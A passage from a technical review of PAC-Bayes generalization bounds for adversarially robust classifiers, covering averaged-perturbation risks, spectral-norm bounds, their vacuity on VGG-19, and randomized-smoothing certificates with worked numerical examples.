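| Uniform noise | Sign | 0.151 | 0.355 | 0.190 | 0.531 | 0.454 |
| Uniform noise | Real-valued | 0.158 | 0.292 | 0.189 | 1.620 | 0.355 |
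| PGD-type | Sign | 0.021 | 0.065 | 0.025 | 0.143 | 0.137 |
| PGD-type | Real-valued | 0.025 | 0.064 | 0.028 | 1.389 | 0.136 |

With PGD-type training and sign-valued voters, the averaged risk is 0.021 and its bound is 0.065. The averaged-max risk is 0.025 and its shared bound is 0.143. Both bounds are informative, and they improve along with the measured risks as the defence gets stronger.

With real-valued voters the shared bound is 1.389 and therefore vacuous, although the vote is almost as accurate. The per-voter bound for the same vote is only 0.136, so the disagreement term must account for the difference. Without the factor of two, that term must be at least 0.63. A real-valued tree might score 0.913 at one perturbation and 0.912 at another, and this tiny difference decides which is its worst. Total variation counts the resulting disagreement between voters in full, even when it barely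 affects the loss. Taking the sign of each voter's output removes nearly all of this disagreement, because a voter that gives the same answer at all 100 perturbations has no unique worst one, and the tie can be broken to match the other voters.

Part of the gap between 0.065 and 0.143 comes from the form of the theorems rather than the harsher risk. The second theorem uses the square-root form, and with 5,000 examples and 20 candidate priors its penalty is at least 0.033 even if the KL divergence is zero. The factor of two raises this to 0.066, nearly half the bound. The proof first derives the tighter kl form, and stopping there would lower the per-voter bound from 0.137 to below 0.1.

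The experiment was repeated on two more pairs of digits and on three pairs from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. The results below are for PGD-type training and attack, the $\ell_2$ norm and sign-valued voters. The last column gives the error of the vote trained with the first bound under plain PGD, without the added noise.

| Task | Averaged risk | Its bound | Averaged-max risk | Shared bound | Error under plain PGD |
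|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 vs 7 | 0.021 | 0.065 | 0.025 | 0.143 | 0.028 |
| 5 vs 6 | 0.045 | 0.157 | 0.055 | 0.227 | 0.057 |
| 4 vs 9 | 0.111 | 0.360 | 0.129 | 0.442 | 0.148 |
| Top vs pullover | 0.077 | 0.203 | 0.081 | 0.279 | 0.108 |
| Sandal vs ankle boot | 0.086 | 0.227 | 0.096 | 0.299 | 0.103 |
| Coat vs shirt | 0.306 | 0.768 | 0.319 | 0.847 | 0.389 |

All of these bounds are below 1, which is a low standard for two equally common classes. A model that always answers "coat" has a risk of 0.5 by every measure here, since no perturbation changes its answer. The bounds for coats and shirts, 0.768 and 0.847, are above 0.5, so they don't show that the vote has a lower risk than this model. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the shared bound for PGD-type training on that task is 0.954 against the PGD-type attack and 1.121 against the IFGSM-type attack.

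Trees trained by minimizing a bound are almost as robust as the same kind of trees trained with ordinary adversarial training. Under plain PGD, the error on 1 vs 7 is 0.028 when minimizing a bound and 0.027 with ordinary adversarial training. On 4 vs 9, the errors are 0.148 and 0.136.

### From the average to the worst case

If $\omega$ produces only permitted perturbations, the risks come in a fixed order:

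$$R_{\mathrm{avg}}(V_Q) \le R_{\max,k}(V_Q) \le R_\varepsilon(V_Q).$$

One random perturbation fools the vote no more often than the most effective of $k$ random perturbations, which fools it no more often than the most effective of all allowed perturbations. The last of these rates is the adversarial risk. The theorems give upper bounds on the first two, but these can be smaller than the adversarial risk, so the bounds don't guarantee a limit on it.

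The averaged risk can be close to 0 even when the adversarial risk is 1. Suppose that on every input, one perturbation in 1,000 fools the model. The averaged risk is 0.001, and the averaged-max risk with $k = 100$ is $1 - 0.999^{100}$, or about 0.095. The adversarial risk is 1, because an attacker who can search will always find a perturbation that fools the model.

A second model might fail on one input in 1,000 under every perturbation and be right on all the others. Its averaged and adversarial risks are both 0.001. The two models have the same averaged risk, but the averaged-max risk can distinguish them because the second model's stays at 0.001 however many perturbations one draws.

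Raising $k$ closes the gap in principle. In the first example, about 4,600 draws bring the averaged-max risk to 0.99. But the share of harmful perturbations can be far smaller than one in 1,000. Suppose a flat decision boundary lies at half the permitted distance from an MNIST image, which has 784 pixels. In 784 dimensions, less than $10^{-48}$ of the $\ell_2$ ball lies beyond that boundary, so no feasible number of uniform draws would find a harmful perturbation.

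This is a good reason to centre $\omega$ on an attack, as Viallard and colleagues do. The drawback is that their 100 perturbations are then nearly the same. On an MNIST image, the added noise has a typical $\ell_2$ length of about 0.16, compared with a radius of 1 for the attack itself. If each draw had fooled the vote independently with probability 0.021, the best of 100 would have succeeded on 88% of the images, but the measured averaged-max risk was 0.025. The 100 draws test the area around a single attack and provide little information about the rest of the ball.

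Viallard and colleagues also prove an inequality in the useful direction:

$$R_\varepsilon(V_Q) \le R_{\mathrm{avg}}(V_Q) + \mathrm{TV}(\Pi\|\Delta).$$

Here $\Pi$ is the distribution of examples after the worst perturbation and $\Delta$ is their distribution after a random one. This total variation term is separate from the disagreement term in the shared bound, which concerns only the $k$ sampled perturbations. In the proof, each risk is the probability that the vote mislabels an example, under $\Pi$ for one and under $\Delta$ for the other, and the total variation distance limits how much they can differ. In the example with one bad perturbation in 1,000, the distance is at least 0.999.

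Mustafa, Liznerski and colleagues (2024), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Risk in Stochastic Neural Networks*, object that this distance is very hard to estimate in practice. They describe the method as minimizing a PAC-Bayes bound on a lower bound of the adversarial loss, and conclude that it gives no guarantee on the adversarial risk for new data. They add noise to the classifier's inputs so that their own bounds can cover the worst-case perturbation.

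The objection is sound. Estimating the distance requires comparing two unknown distributions over images, and one of them depends on the exact worst perturbation for the final vote, which the approach was meant to avoid computing. The value may also be useless. Suppose inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the attacker always adds 0.1, and the random perturbation is uniform between $-0.1$ and 0.1. The two perturbed distributions overlap almost everywhere and the distance is 0.1. Now suppose the only possible inputs are 0 and 1. The attacker moves them to 0.1 and 1.1, and a random perturbation has zero probability of landing on exactly those points, so the distance is 1 and the inequality is vacuous. Different images tend to be much further apart than $\varepsilon$, so real data are probably closer to the second case.

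The paper doesn't report a value for this distance. Instead, it compares its bounds with the error under plain PGD. Every bound in the second table above is larger than that error, and the paper concludes that the bounds also give non-vacuous guarantees on the adversarial risk. That does not follow, because the error under PGD is only a lower bound on the adversarial risk. Plain PGD had a higher error than the 100 noisy copies on all six tasks, but for the undefended vote on 1 vs 7 the order was reversed, with 0.245 under plain PGD and 0.263 on average under the noisy copies. The true adversarial risk can't be lower than the average risk over permitted perturbations, so PGD probably missed some errors there. The noise may also have pushed some perturbations slightly outside the permitted radius.

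A majority vote with more structure can have a worst-case guarantee. *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (Jin, Yi and Huang, 2025) studies a vote over networks with random noise in both the weights and the input. Its PAC-Bayes bound covers every $\ell_2$ perturbation within a certain radius, without a correction like the one above. But the theorem sets that radius, which depends on the networks' weights, so the user can't simply choose the $\varepsilon$ at which the guarantee holds. The bound also counts a training example as an error if the vote gets it right by too small a margin.

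### The case for an average

Viallard and colleagues defend the relaxation mainly because it makes a guarantee possible. Averages over perturbations fit PAC-Bayes theory, the resulting bounds are tight enough to be informative, and an algorithm can minimize them directly. Viallard and colleagues also consider accidental noise, which can cause a classifier to err without an attacker, and they mention aircraft navigation by camera. The average is the right quantity for noise, because if one perturbation in 1,000 causes an error and nobody is choosing the perturbations, the error rate is 0.001.

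Others have argued for the average on grounds unrelated to PAC-Bayes. In *PRBench*, Zhang and colleagues say that many applications only need to keep the risk from adversarial examples below an acceptable level, not remove every such example. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) places the average and the worst case at opposite ends of a range of measures. The averaged-max risk falls within that range, and $k$ determines how close it is to the worst case.

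*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) argues for a criterion between average and worst-case robustness. It describes adversarial training as overly conservative and proposes that a model should be robust to most perturbations of each input, with errors allowed on a small proportion. This differs from the averaged risk because the allowance applies to each input separately. With an allowance of 1%, the model that errs on one perturbation in 1,000 for every input would meet this requirement everywhere, while the model that always errs on one input in 1,000 would not meet it on that input.

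The choice also affects training. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, derive a method from a lower bound on the probability that a prediction survives random noise. The method samples several adversarial examples around each image and weights each in proportion to $e^{-c\,\ell}$, where $\ell$ is its loss and $c$ is a constant, so examples with a higher loss get less weight. With $c = 1$ and two examples with losses of 1 and 3, the example with a loss of 1 gets 88% of the weight. Worst-case training would use only the example with a loss of 3. In their experiments, the method consistently raised robustness to random noise.

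However, a model trained for the worst case usually does well on average too. *PRBench* compared 229 models across seven data sets and ten architectures. In most cases, adversarial training improved both kinds of robustness more than the methods designed for random perturbations did, with little or no extra effort. Good average robustness did not come with worst-case robustness. The methods designed for random perturbations had smaller generalization gaps and higher accuracy on unperturbed images.

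## The view that weight norms can bound the worst-case risk of one network

Viallard and colleagues bound the error of a weighted vote under random perturbations. Norm-based PAC-Bayes bounds instead limit the adversarial risk of a single fixed network, which is what someone deploying that network needs if they expect an attacker to search for the worst perturbation. Their proofs add random noise to the weights, apply the PAC-Bayes theorem to the noisy networks, and then remove the noise. The penalty depends on the norms of the weight matrices and is enormous for realistic networks.

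### Removing the noise from the weights

A classifier gives every class $j$ a score $f_\theta(x)_j$ and predicts the class with the highest score. Its margin on an example is the score of the correct label minus the best of the other scores:

$$m_\theta(x,y) = f_\theta(x)_y - \max_{j\ne y} f_\theta(x)_j.$$

The margin is positive when the prediction is right. The margin loss at level $\gamma$ counts an example as an error if its margin is at most $\gamma$, so it also penalizes correct predictions with small margins. Here $\gamma$ is a margin, not a stability constant. We write $\hat R^\gamma(\theta)$ for the share of training examples with a margin of at most $\gamma$.

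Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2017), in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks*, show how to turn a bound for noisy networks into a bound for a single network. They add random noise $u$ to the weights and assume that, with probability at least one half, the noise moves every score by less than $\gamma/4$ on every possible input. They then discard the draws of noise that break this condition, so each remaining draw changes the margin by less than $\gamma/2$.

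If the original network gets a new input wrong, its margin there is at most 0, so the noisy network's margin is below $\gamma/2$. The original network's error rate is therefore at most the noisy network's margin loss at level $\gamma/2$. On the training set, wherever the noisy network's margin is at most $\gamma/2$, the original network's margin is below $\gamma$, so the noisy network's margin loss at level $\gamma/2$ is at most the original network's margin loss at level $\gamma$. The PAC-Bayes theorem links the noisy network's loss on new data to its loss on the training set, and these two comparisons replace those losses with the original network's error rate and training margin loss.

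Discarding draws raises the KL divergence from $\mathrm{KL}$ to at most $2(\mathrm{KL}+1)$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every $\theta$ with suitable noise then satisfies

$$R(\theta) \le \hat R^\gamma(\theta) + 4\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\theta+u\,\|\,P) + \ln\frac{6n}{\delta}}{n-1}}.$$

The noise affects the bound even though the user never has to run a noisy network. The divergence between two normal distributions falls as their variance grows, so a network that tolerates more noise in its weights gets a tighter bound.

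### Spectral complexity

The spectral norm $\|W\|_2$ of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector. Take a network with $d$ layers, weight matrices $W_1,\dots,W_d$ and ReLU activations, which replace negative values with zero. If the noise $U_i$ in each layer has a spectral norm of at most $\|W_i\|_2/d$, it moves the output on an input of length at most $B$ by no more than

$$eB\prod_{i=1}^d\|W_i\|_2\sum_{i=1}^d\frac{\|U_i\|_2}{\|W_i\|_2}.$$

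The noise in one layer creates an error, and each later layer can multiply that error by its own spectral norm. The factor $e$ allows for the noise in the other layers, since $(1+1/d)^d < e$.

Neyshabur and colleagues give every weight normal noise with the same variance, make the variance as large as the margin condition allows, and centre the prior at zero. The right variance depends on the trained weights, which the prior must not depend on. They therefore prove the bound for a grid of variances and combine the results with a union bound. For layers of at most $H$ units, this gives

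$$R(\theta) \le \hat R^\gamma(\theta) + O\left(\sqrt{\frac{B^2d^2H\ln(dH)\,\Phi(\theta) + \ln\frac{dn}{\delta}}{\gamma^2n}}\right), \qquad \Phi(\theta) = (s_1s_2\cdots s_d)^2\,(r_1+r_2+\dots+r_d).$$

Here $O$ omits a constant factor, $s_i = \|W_i\|_2$ is the spectral norm of layer $i$, and $r_i = \|W_i\|_F^2/s_i^2$, where $\|W_i\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared weights in that layer.

$\Phi$ is the spectral complexity. Its product limits how much the network can amplify a change in its input. Each ratio $r_i$ is between 1 and the rank of the matrix, and is roughly the number of directions the layer uses. For ten layers, the product is 1 if every spectral norm is 1, but $2^{20}$, or about a million, if every spectral norm is 2.

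Neyshabur and colleagues acknowledge that, even with the most favourable product and margin, their bound beats one based on the number of parameters only if the weight matrices have some structure, such as low rank or many similar units. They add that an improved bound by Bartlett and colleagues is always at least as good as theirs, and that numerical bounds for randomized networks are much tighter.

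### When the worst perturbation moves with the weights

Repeating the proof with attacked inputs to bound the adversarial risk would require showing that a little weight noise barely changes the scores at the worst perturbation. But the noisy network has a different worst perturbation, which can be far from the original one.

A small example has one input, two classes and one weight $\theta$. The score for the correct class is $10x'+2$, and the score for the other class is $10x' + |x'| + \theta x'$. The attacker may choose any $x'$ between $-1$ and 1. At $\theta = 0.001$, the worst choice is $x'=1$, which gives scores of 12 and 11.001. At $\theta=-0.001$, the worst choice is $x'=-1$, which gives scores of $-8$ and $-8.999$. Changing the weight by 0.002 therefore changes both worst-case scores by 20.

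Farnia, Zhang and Tse (2018), in *Generalizable Adversarial Training via Spectral Normalization*, avoid such jumps by bounding the error against specific attacks under an added assumption. Their simplest case is the $\ell_2$ version of FGSM, which moves the input a distance $\varepsilon$ along the loss gradient. They assume that this gradient has length at least $\kappa > 0$ for every label, every network in the class and every input within $\varepsilon$ of the possible data. A small change in the gradient can then change its direction only slightly, so the perturbation also changes only slightly.

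The cost is an extra factor in the spectral complexity:

$$\Big(1+\frac{\varepsilon}{\kappa}\,(s_1s_2\cdots s_d)\,(s_1+s_1s_2+\dots+s_1s_2\cdots s_d)\Big)^2.$$

With ten layers of spectral norm 1, $\varepsilon=1$ and $\kappa=0.01$, this is $1001^2$, which makes the bound about a thousand times larger. The bound grows without limit as $\kappa$ approaches zero. If a one-dimensional gradient changes from 0.001 to $-0.001$, the attack switches from $+\varepsilon$ to $-\varepsilon$, and the proof can't rule this out without a positive $\kappa$.

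Farnia and colleagues also cover an attack with several gradient steps, again assuming a positive $\kappa$. If the steps are too large relative to $\kappa$, this bound can grow exponentially with the number of steps. A further bound covers an attack with a quadratic penalty on the perturbation's distance from the input instead of a fixed limit. With a large enough penalty, each input has a single best perturbation, as in the favourable case of Farnia and Ozdaglar.

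All three theorems require smooth activations, which excludes ReLU. As evidence for the gradient assumption, the paper plots gradient lengths for AlexNet, an image classifier, after training on CIFAR-10 with limits on the spectral norms. The lengths stay away from zero, but the plot covers only training images, and the theorem also requires the condition to hold for all nearby inputs. The assumption is also less plausible after successful training, because the usual classification loss becomes nearly flat around an image that the network classifies with high confidence.

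The bounds did suggest a useful training method, spectral normalization, which scales down any layer whose spectral norm exceeds a chosen limit. On AlexNet, it raised test accuracy by 9 percentage points under the single-step attack, 11 under the multi-step attack and 4 under the penalized one. Farnia and colleagues tried 42 combinations of data set, architecture and training scheme, and test accuracy improved in almost all of them.

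### Following the margin instead of the scores

In the example with two classes, both scores jumped by about 20, but the margin at the worst input was 0.999 before and after. Xiao, Sun and Luo (2023), in *PAC-Bayesian Spectrally-Normalized Bounds for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, build their proof on this fact. (All three also worked on the 2022 stability analysis.) They define the robust margin as the smallest margin the attacker can produce,

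$$m_\theta^\varepsilon(x,y) = \min_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon} m_\theta(x',y).$$

The robust margin loss at level $\gamma$ counts an example as an error if its robust margin is at most $\gamma$. At $\gamma = 0$, its expected value is the adversarial risk for the 0–1 loss, with ties counted as errors.

Their key lemma has a short proof. Let $a$ be the worst input for weights $\theta$, and $b$ the worst input for weights $\theta'$. Since $a$ minimizes the margin under $\theta$, replacing it with $b$ can't lower that margin:

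$$m_\theta^\varepsilon - m_{\theta'}^\varepsilon = m_\theta(a) - m_{\theta'}(b) \le m_\theta(b) - m_{\theta'}(b).$$

Exchanging the roles of the two networks gives

$$m_{\theta'}^\varepsilon - m_\theta^\varepsilon \le m_{\theta'}(a) - m_\theta(a).$$

So the robust margin changes by no more than the larger of the ordinary margin's changes at $a$ and $b$. Each of these changes compares two sets of weights on the same input, the case Neyshabur and colleagues had already solved, so the distance between $a$ and $b$ doesn't matter. Both have length at most $B+\varepsilon$, so $B+\varepsilon$ replaces $B$ in the bound on how far noise can move the margin.

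The noise-removal argument also needs only margins, and the rest of the proof carries over. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every $\theta$ satisfies

$$R_\varepsilon(\theta) \le \hat R_\varepsilon^\gamma(\theta) + O\left(\sqrt{\frac{(B+\varepsilon)^2d^2H\ln(dH)\,\Phi(\theta)+\ln\frac{dn}{\delta}}{\gamma^2n}}\right).$$

This covers the exact worst perturbation, allows ReLU and needs no $\kappa$. As before, an attack can only approximate the first term.

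Replacing $B$ with $B+\varepsilon$ makes very little difference. A CIFAR-10 image with colour values between 0 and 1 has an $\ell_2$ norm of at most $\sqrt{3072}$, or about 55, so an $\ell_2$ attack of radius 0.5 raises this factor by about 1%. For an $\ell_\infty$ attack of radius $8/255$, the factor rises by about 3% in the version of the theorem for other norms.

Xiao and colleagues extend the result to any set of permitted inputs by replacing $B+\varepsilon$ with the length of the longest permitted input. The lemma still holds because its proof requires only that both networks have the same set of permitted inputs. They also cover a simple form of residual network (ResNet), in which each layer adds its input to its output. For these networks, $\|W_i\|_2+1$ replaces $\|W_i\|_2$ in the spectral complexity. With ten layers of spectral norm 1, this raises the product of squared norms from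 1 to about a million.

### Bounds in the billions

Xiao and colleagues evaluated the bounds on VGG-19, a deep image classifier, after ordinary and adversarial training. In the table, a bound of 1 would mean a gap of 100%.

| Data set | Ordinary gap | Bound of Neyshabur and colleagues | Robust gap | Bound of Xiao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.13% | $1.33\times10^4$ | 9.67% | $3.23\times10^4$ |
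| CIFAR-10 | 9.21% | $1.34\times10^9$ | 51.41% | $5.97\times10^{10}$ |
| CIFAR-100 | 23.61% | $3.41\times10^{11}$ | 78.82% | $1.66\times10^{13}$ |

Every bound is vacuous. Reducing the robust bound on CIFAR-10 to 1 would take about $10^{26}$ training images if the weights and margins stayed the same. Xiao and colleagues name this as their main limitation and say that finding smaller norm-based bounds is an open problem for both robust and ordinary training.

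On CIFAR-10, the robust bound is 45 times the ordinary one. Only a few percent of that comes from $\varepsilon$, so most of the increase must come from the weights and margins. Xiao and colleagues report that adversarial training produces a much larger spectral complexity than ordinary training, and they suggest that this probably contributes to the wide robust gap. In their view, the extra terms in earlier robust bounds were products of the proofs and are unrelated to why robust generalization is poor.

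That warning also applies to spectral complexity, because a term in an upper bound need not be a cause. The table supports the explanation only roughly. For each data set, the larger bound goes with the larger gap, but the sizes of the increases don't match. From ordinary to adversarial training, the bound grows by a factor of 2.4 on MNIST and 49 on CIFAR-100, while the gap grows by a factor of 8.6 on MNIST and 3.3 on CIFAR-100. The robust gap on MNIST and the ordinary gap on CIFAR-10 are almost equal, yet their bounds differ by a factor of about 41,000.

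### Are these uniform-convergence bounds in disguise?

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, argue that better constants would not fix such bounds. They trained five-layer networks on MNIST training sets of different sizes $n$, one image at a time, until 99% of the training images had a margin of at least 10. The test error fell roughly as $n^{-0.43}$, but the bound of Neyshabur and colleagues grew at least as fast as $n^{0.68}$ because the weight norms increased with $n$. At these rates, ten times the data would cut the error by almost two thirds and raise the bound nearly fivefold. The bounds behaved better with larger batches.

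Their theoretical objection concerns uniform convergence, the strategy behind the counting bound for $M$ models. It requires training and test error to be close for every model in a set at once. One can shrink the set to only the models that the training algorithm produces, but Nagarajan and Kolter construct cases in which even this fails. In these cases, a trained model is almost always right on new data but gets every example wrong in another typical training set. Any guarantee that covers all these models and training sets together must therefore allow training and test error to differ by nearly 1.

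PAC-Bayes bounds usually limit only how far test error can exceed training error, but the underlying theorem makes the noisy network's training and test errors close in both directions. For a linear classifier with far more parameters than training examples, Nagarajan and Kolter show that removing the noise then leads to the same failure, even with the best possible prior and the best noise for each model. If the true gap is at most 0.01, the bound is still at least 0.965. Their result concerns ordinary error, but the robust bound uses the same technique and reduces to the ordinary bound at $\varepsilon=0$.

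Defenders of this view can reply that the constructions show only that the technique can fail for some networks. Nagarajan and Kolter themselves say that uniform convergence may still work with explicit regularization such as weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training. Spectral normalization is also explicit regularization, and it directly limits the product in $\Phi$.

Nagarajan and Kolter ask why the generalization gap is so small, but in adversarial training the gap is large. The robust gap for VGG-19 on CIFAR-10 is 51 points, and a bound of 0.965 would be less than twice that. Their theorem therefore doesn't explain a bound of 60 billion. Most of that must come from looser steps in the proof, such as multiplying each layer's worst case by the next layer's.

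### Fitting the noise to the network

One such step is giving every weight the same amount of noise. Yi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds*, treat the shape of the noise as something to optimize. A sensitivity matrix $A_i$ for each layer limits how much noise in that layer can move the output:

$$\|f_{\theta+u}(x)-f_\theta(x)\|_\infty^2 \le \sum_{i=1}^d\|A_iu_i\|_2^2.$$

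They then look for the normal distribution with the smallest KL divergence that makes this sum satisfy the margin condition with probability at least 1/2. The best covariance is proportional to $(I+cA_i^\top A_i)^{-1}$, where $c$ depends on the weights and the margin. With $c=1$, a direction of sensitivity 3 gets a tenth of the variance of a direction that doesn't affect the output.

Different assumptions about the sensitivity matrix give different bounds. A diagonal matrix treats weights separately, a low-rank one uses the fact that few directions matter, and a circulant one suits the repeated weights of a convolution. Yi and colleagues recover several earlier bounds as special cases and obtain others that are as tight or tighter. These results are for ordinary error. The bound would stay close to 1 in Nagarajan and Kolter's linear example, even with optimal noise.

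Liang, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *PAC-Bayesian Adversarially Robust Generalization for Message Passing Graph Neural Networks*, extend the framework to adversarial risk. A message-passing network updates each node of a graph using its neighbours, and here it assigns the whole graph to one of $K$ classes. The attacker may change each node's features by up to $\varepsilon$ and may rewire the edges without limit. The bound again contains $B+\varepsilon$, where $B$ now limits the features of a single node. The bound is the same however many edges the attacker changes, because the normalized matrix used to pass messages has a spectral norm of at most 1 for every graph. Liang and colleagues leave a finer treatment of edge changes to future work.

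An earlier robust bound for graph networks had the same form as that of Xiao and colleagues, including the factor $H\ln(dH)$. The new bound replaces this factor with $K$, the number of outputs. For five layers of 256 units and two classes, the factor falls from about 1,830 to 2, which would make the bound some 30 times smaller, all else equal. The idea is that the network responds to at most $K$ directions of noise in each block of weights. However, the proof treats the change in the output as exactly linear in the noise, which is true only for very small noise. It also takes the sensitive directions from a single graph, although they vary between graphs and noise removal needs one distribution that works for all of them. The factor $K$ is therefore less secure than the rest of the result.

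### Turning a bound into a training method

Jin, Yi and colleagues (*S2O*, 2026) use a bound of this type to design a penalty for adversarial training. They start from the proof of Xiao and colleagues but let the noise in different weights be correlated. The resulting bound contains the noise's correlation matrix and shrinks as the correlations weaken.

Computing this matrix at every training step would be far too slow, so S2O relies on a chain of approximations:

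1. It replaces the determinant and spectral norms in the bound with the sum of the squared correlations.
2. It estimates the correlations from the curvature of the loss, and keeps only the part of the estimate that comes from the activations entering a layer.
3. It applies the penalty to the last layer alone, once for clean images and once for attacked ones.

The result is roughly a penalty on redundancy among the units that feed the last layer.

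The theorem is a weak justification for this penalty because the noise is introduced only for the proof, and the prover can choose it. Among the correlation matrices that the theorem allows, independent noise already gives the smallest bound, whatever the correlations in the trained network. The main evidence for S2O is its measured effect.

Jin and colleagues varied the strength of the penalty for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with $\varepsilon=8/255$. The table gives accuracies in percent and gaps in percentage points. The training and test columns use 20-step PGD, and AutoAttack combines four attacks and is stronger than 20-step PGD.

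| Penalty strength | Clean test accuracy | Training accuracy, PGD | Test accuracy, PGD | Gap | Test accuracy, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.41 | 62.33 | 52.77 | 9.56 | 47.1 |
| 0.05 | 83.22 | 61.99 | 53.82 | 8.17 | 48.5 |
| 0.1 | 83.65 | 61.50 | 55.11 | 6.39 | 48.3 |
| 0.2 | 83.43 | 60.27 | 54.59 | 5.68 | 47.8 |
| 0.3 | 82.89 | 59.36 | 54.24 | 5.12 | 46.5 |
| 0.4 | 82.54 | 58.41 | 52.92 | 5.49 | 46.7 |

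At a penalty strength of 0.1, test accuracy under PGD rises by 2.3 points and the gap shrinks by 3.2 points, while training takes about 20% longer. Most of the reduction in the gap comes from better test accuracy, unlike when Xing and colleagues added noise to plain adversarial training. Under AutoAttack, accuracy rises by only 1.2 points. At a strength of 0.3, the gap is the smallest in the table, but accuracy under AutoAttack is lower than with no penalty.

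Other networks show a similar pattern. Adding S2O to TRADES on a wide ResNet raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 52.7% to 54.1%. When training already included adversarial weight perturbation, which perturbs the weights as well as the images, S2O raised accuracy under PGD from 59.67% to 61.12% but lowered it under AutoAttack from 56.2% to 55.9%. Jin and colleagues also confirmed that the penalty weakens the estimated correlations, as intended, but they did not compute the bound for any of these networks.

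## The view that randomized networks can be given numerical guarantees

Norm-based proofs add noise to a network's weights and then remove it, a step that makes the bound much looser. Mustafa and colleagues keep the noise and also add noise to the inputs. They developed the method from a workshop paper, *Non-vacuous PAC-Bayes bounds for Models under Adversarial Corruptions* (Mustafa, Liznerski and colleagues, 2023). The method gives upper bounds below 1 on the adversarial risk of networks with millions of parameters, but only for randomized classifiers.

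### Randomized smoothing

The input noise comes from a technique that Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) developed in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. Take any classifier $h$. The smoothed classifier $g$ returns the label that $h$ gives most often when one adds normal noise to the input:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c\ \Pr_{\xi\sim N(0,\sigma^2I)}\big[h(x+\xi)=c\big].$$

Suppose there are two classes, $\sigma = 0.5$, and $h$ returns label A on 95% of the noisy copies of $x$. An attacker who moves $x$ by a distance $r$ also moves the centre of the noise by $r$. For small $r$, the old and new noise distributions overlap heavily, so the share of copies labelled A can't fall far below 95%.

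The worst-case classifier is the one whose region for label A loses the most probability when the input is perturbed. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, this region has a flat boundary, and the attacker moves the input straight towards it. The input starts $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(0.95) = 0.5\times1.645 \approx 0.82$ from the boundary, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. After a move of length $r$, the probability of label A is $\Phi\big((0.82-r)/0.5\big)$. This is 0.74 at $r=0.5$ and falls to one half only at $r=0.82$, so no shorter perturbation can change the output of $g$.

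With more than two classes, let $p_A$ be the probability of the most frequent label and $p_B$ that of the runner-up. The certified radius is

$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big).$$

The argument depends only on these probabilities, so $h$ can be a network of any size. The certificate applies to $g$, while $h$ may still be vulnerable to adversarial perturbations. More noise increases the radius for a given $p_A$, but it also makes the images harder to classify, which lowers $p_A$.

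### A loss that covers every perturbation

Let $h_\theta$ be a network with weights $\theta$ and $g_\theta$ its smoothed version. Mustafa and colleagues define a robust loss that is 0 if $g_\theta$ classifies the example correctly with a certified radius of at least $\varepsilon$, and 1 otherwise.

This loss is never below the adversarial loss of $g_\theta$. If it is 0, then $g_\theta$ is right and no permitted perturbation changes its answer, so the adversarial loss is also 0. If it is 1, the adversarial loss can't be higher, because 1 is the maximum. The robust loss can overstate the adversarial loss, though. With $\varepsilon=0.5$, it counts a correct prediction certified only to 0.4 as an error, even if no attack of size 0.5 would succeed.

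The robust loss lies between 0 and 1 and contains no search for a perturbation, so the ordinary PAC-Bayes theorem applies to it. Write $\hat C(Q)$ for its average over the training set and over networks drawn from $Q$, and $\mathrm{kl}^{-1}(q,c)$ for the largest $p$ with $\mathrm{kl}(q\|p)\le c$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every posterior $Q$ satisfies

$$R_\varepsilon(Q) \le \mathrm{kl}^{-1}\left(\hat C(Q),\ \frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln\frac{2\sqrt n}{\delta}}{n}\right),$$

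where $R_\varepsilon(Q)$ is the average adversarial risk of the smoothed networks. The averaged risks of Viallard and colleagues can be lower than the adversarial risk, whereas the robust loss can only overstate it. The bound also avoids the product of spectral norms in the theorem of Xiao and colleagues, since nobody has to remove the weight noise.

### Estimating the certificate

Computing $\hat C(Q)$ exactly would require averaging over infinitely many networks and noise vectors. Mustafa and colleagues estimate it by sampling:

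1. They draw $J=300$ sets of weights from $Q$.
2. For each network and training image, they classify 100 noisy copies and pick the most frequent label.
3. They classify 10,000 fresh noisy copies and use the count of that label to compute a lower confidence limit $p$ on its probability. The limit is too high with probability at most $\alpha = 0.001$.
4. They count an error unless the label is correct, $p$ is above one half, and $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is at least $\varepsilon$.

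Let $\hat A$ be the resulting share of errors among the $Jn$ pairs of networks and images. Some of the confidence limits will be too high. With probability at least $1-\delta''$, correcting for them gives an upper bound on the robust loss of the sampled networks:

$$B = \hat A+\alpha+\sqrt{\frac{2\alpha(1-\alpha)\ln(1/\delta'')}{Jn}}+\frac{\ln(1/\delta'')}{3Jn}.$$

The 300 networks are only a sample from $Q$, and the training images are only a sample of all images. Each of these facts requires its own kl inversion, which gives

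$$R_\varepsilon(Q)\le \mathrm{kl}^{-1}\left(\mathrm{kl}^{-1}\Big(B,\ \frac{\ln(2/\delta')}{J}\Big),\ \frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln\frac{2\sqrt n}{\delta}}{n}\right).$$

The inner inversion fails with probability at most $\delta'$ and the outer one with probability at most $\delta$. The experiments set all three failure probabilities to 0.01, so the final bound holds with probability at least 97%.

For example, if $\hat A = 0.40$ with 15,000 images and a KL divergence of 500, the correction for the confidence limits raises the error to 0.401, the inner inversion raises it to about 0.495, and the outer inversion gives a bound of 0.62. With unlimited sampling, the bound would be 0.53. Drawing 3,000 networks instead of 300 would reduce the inner inversion's increase from nine points to about three, but would take ten times as much computation.

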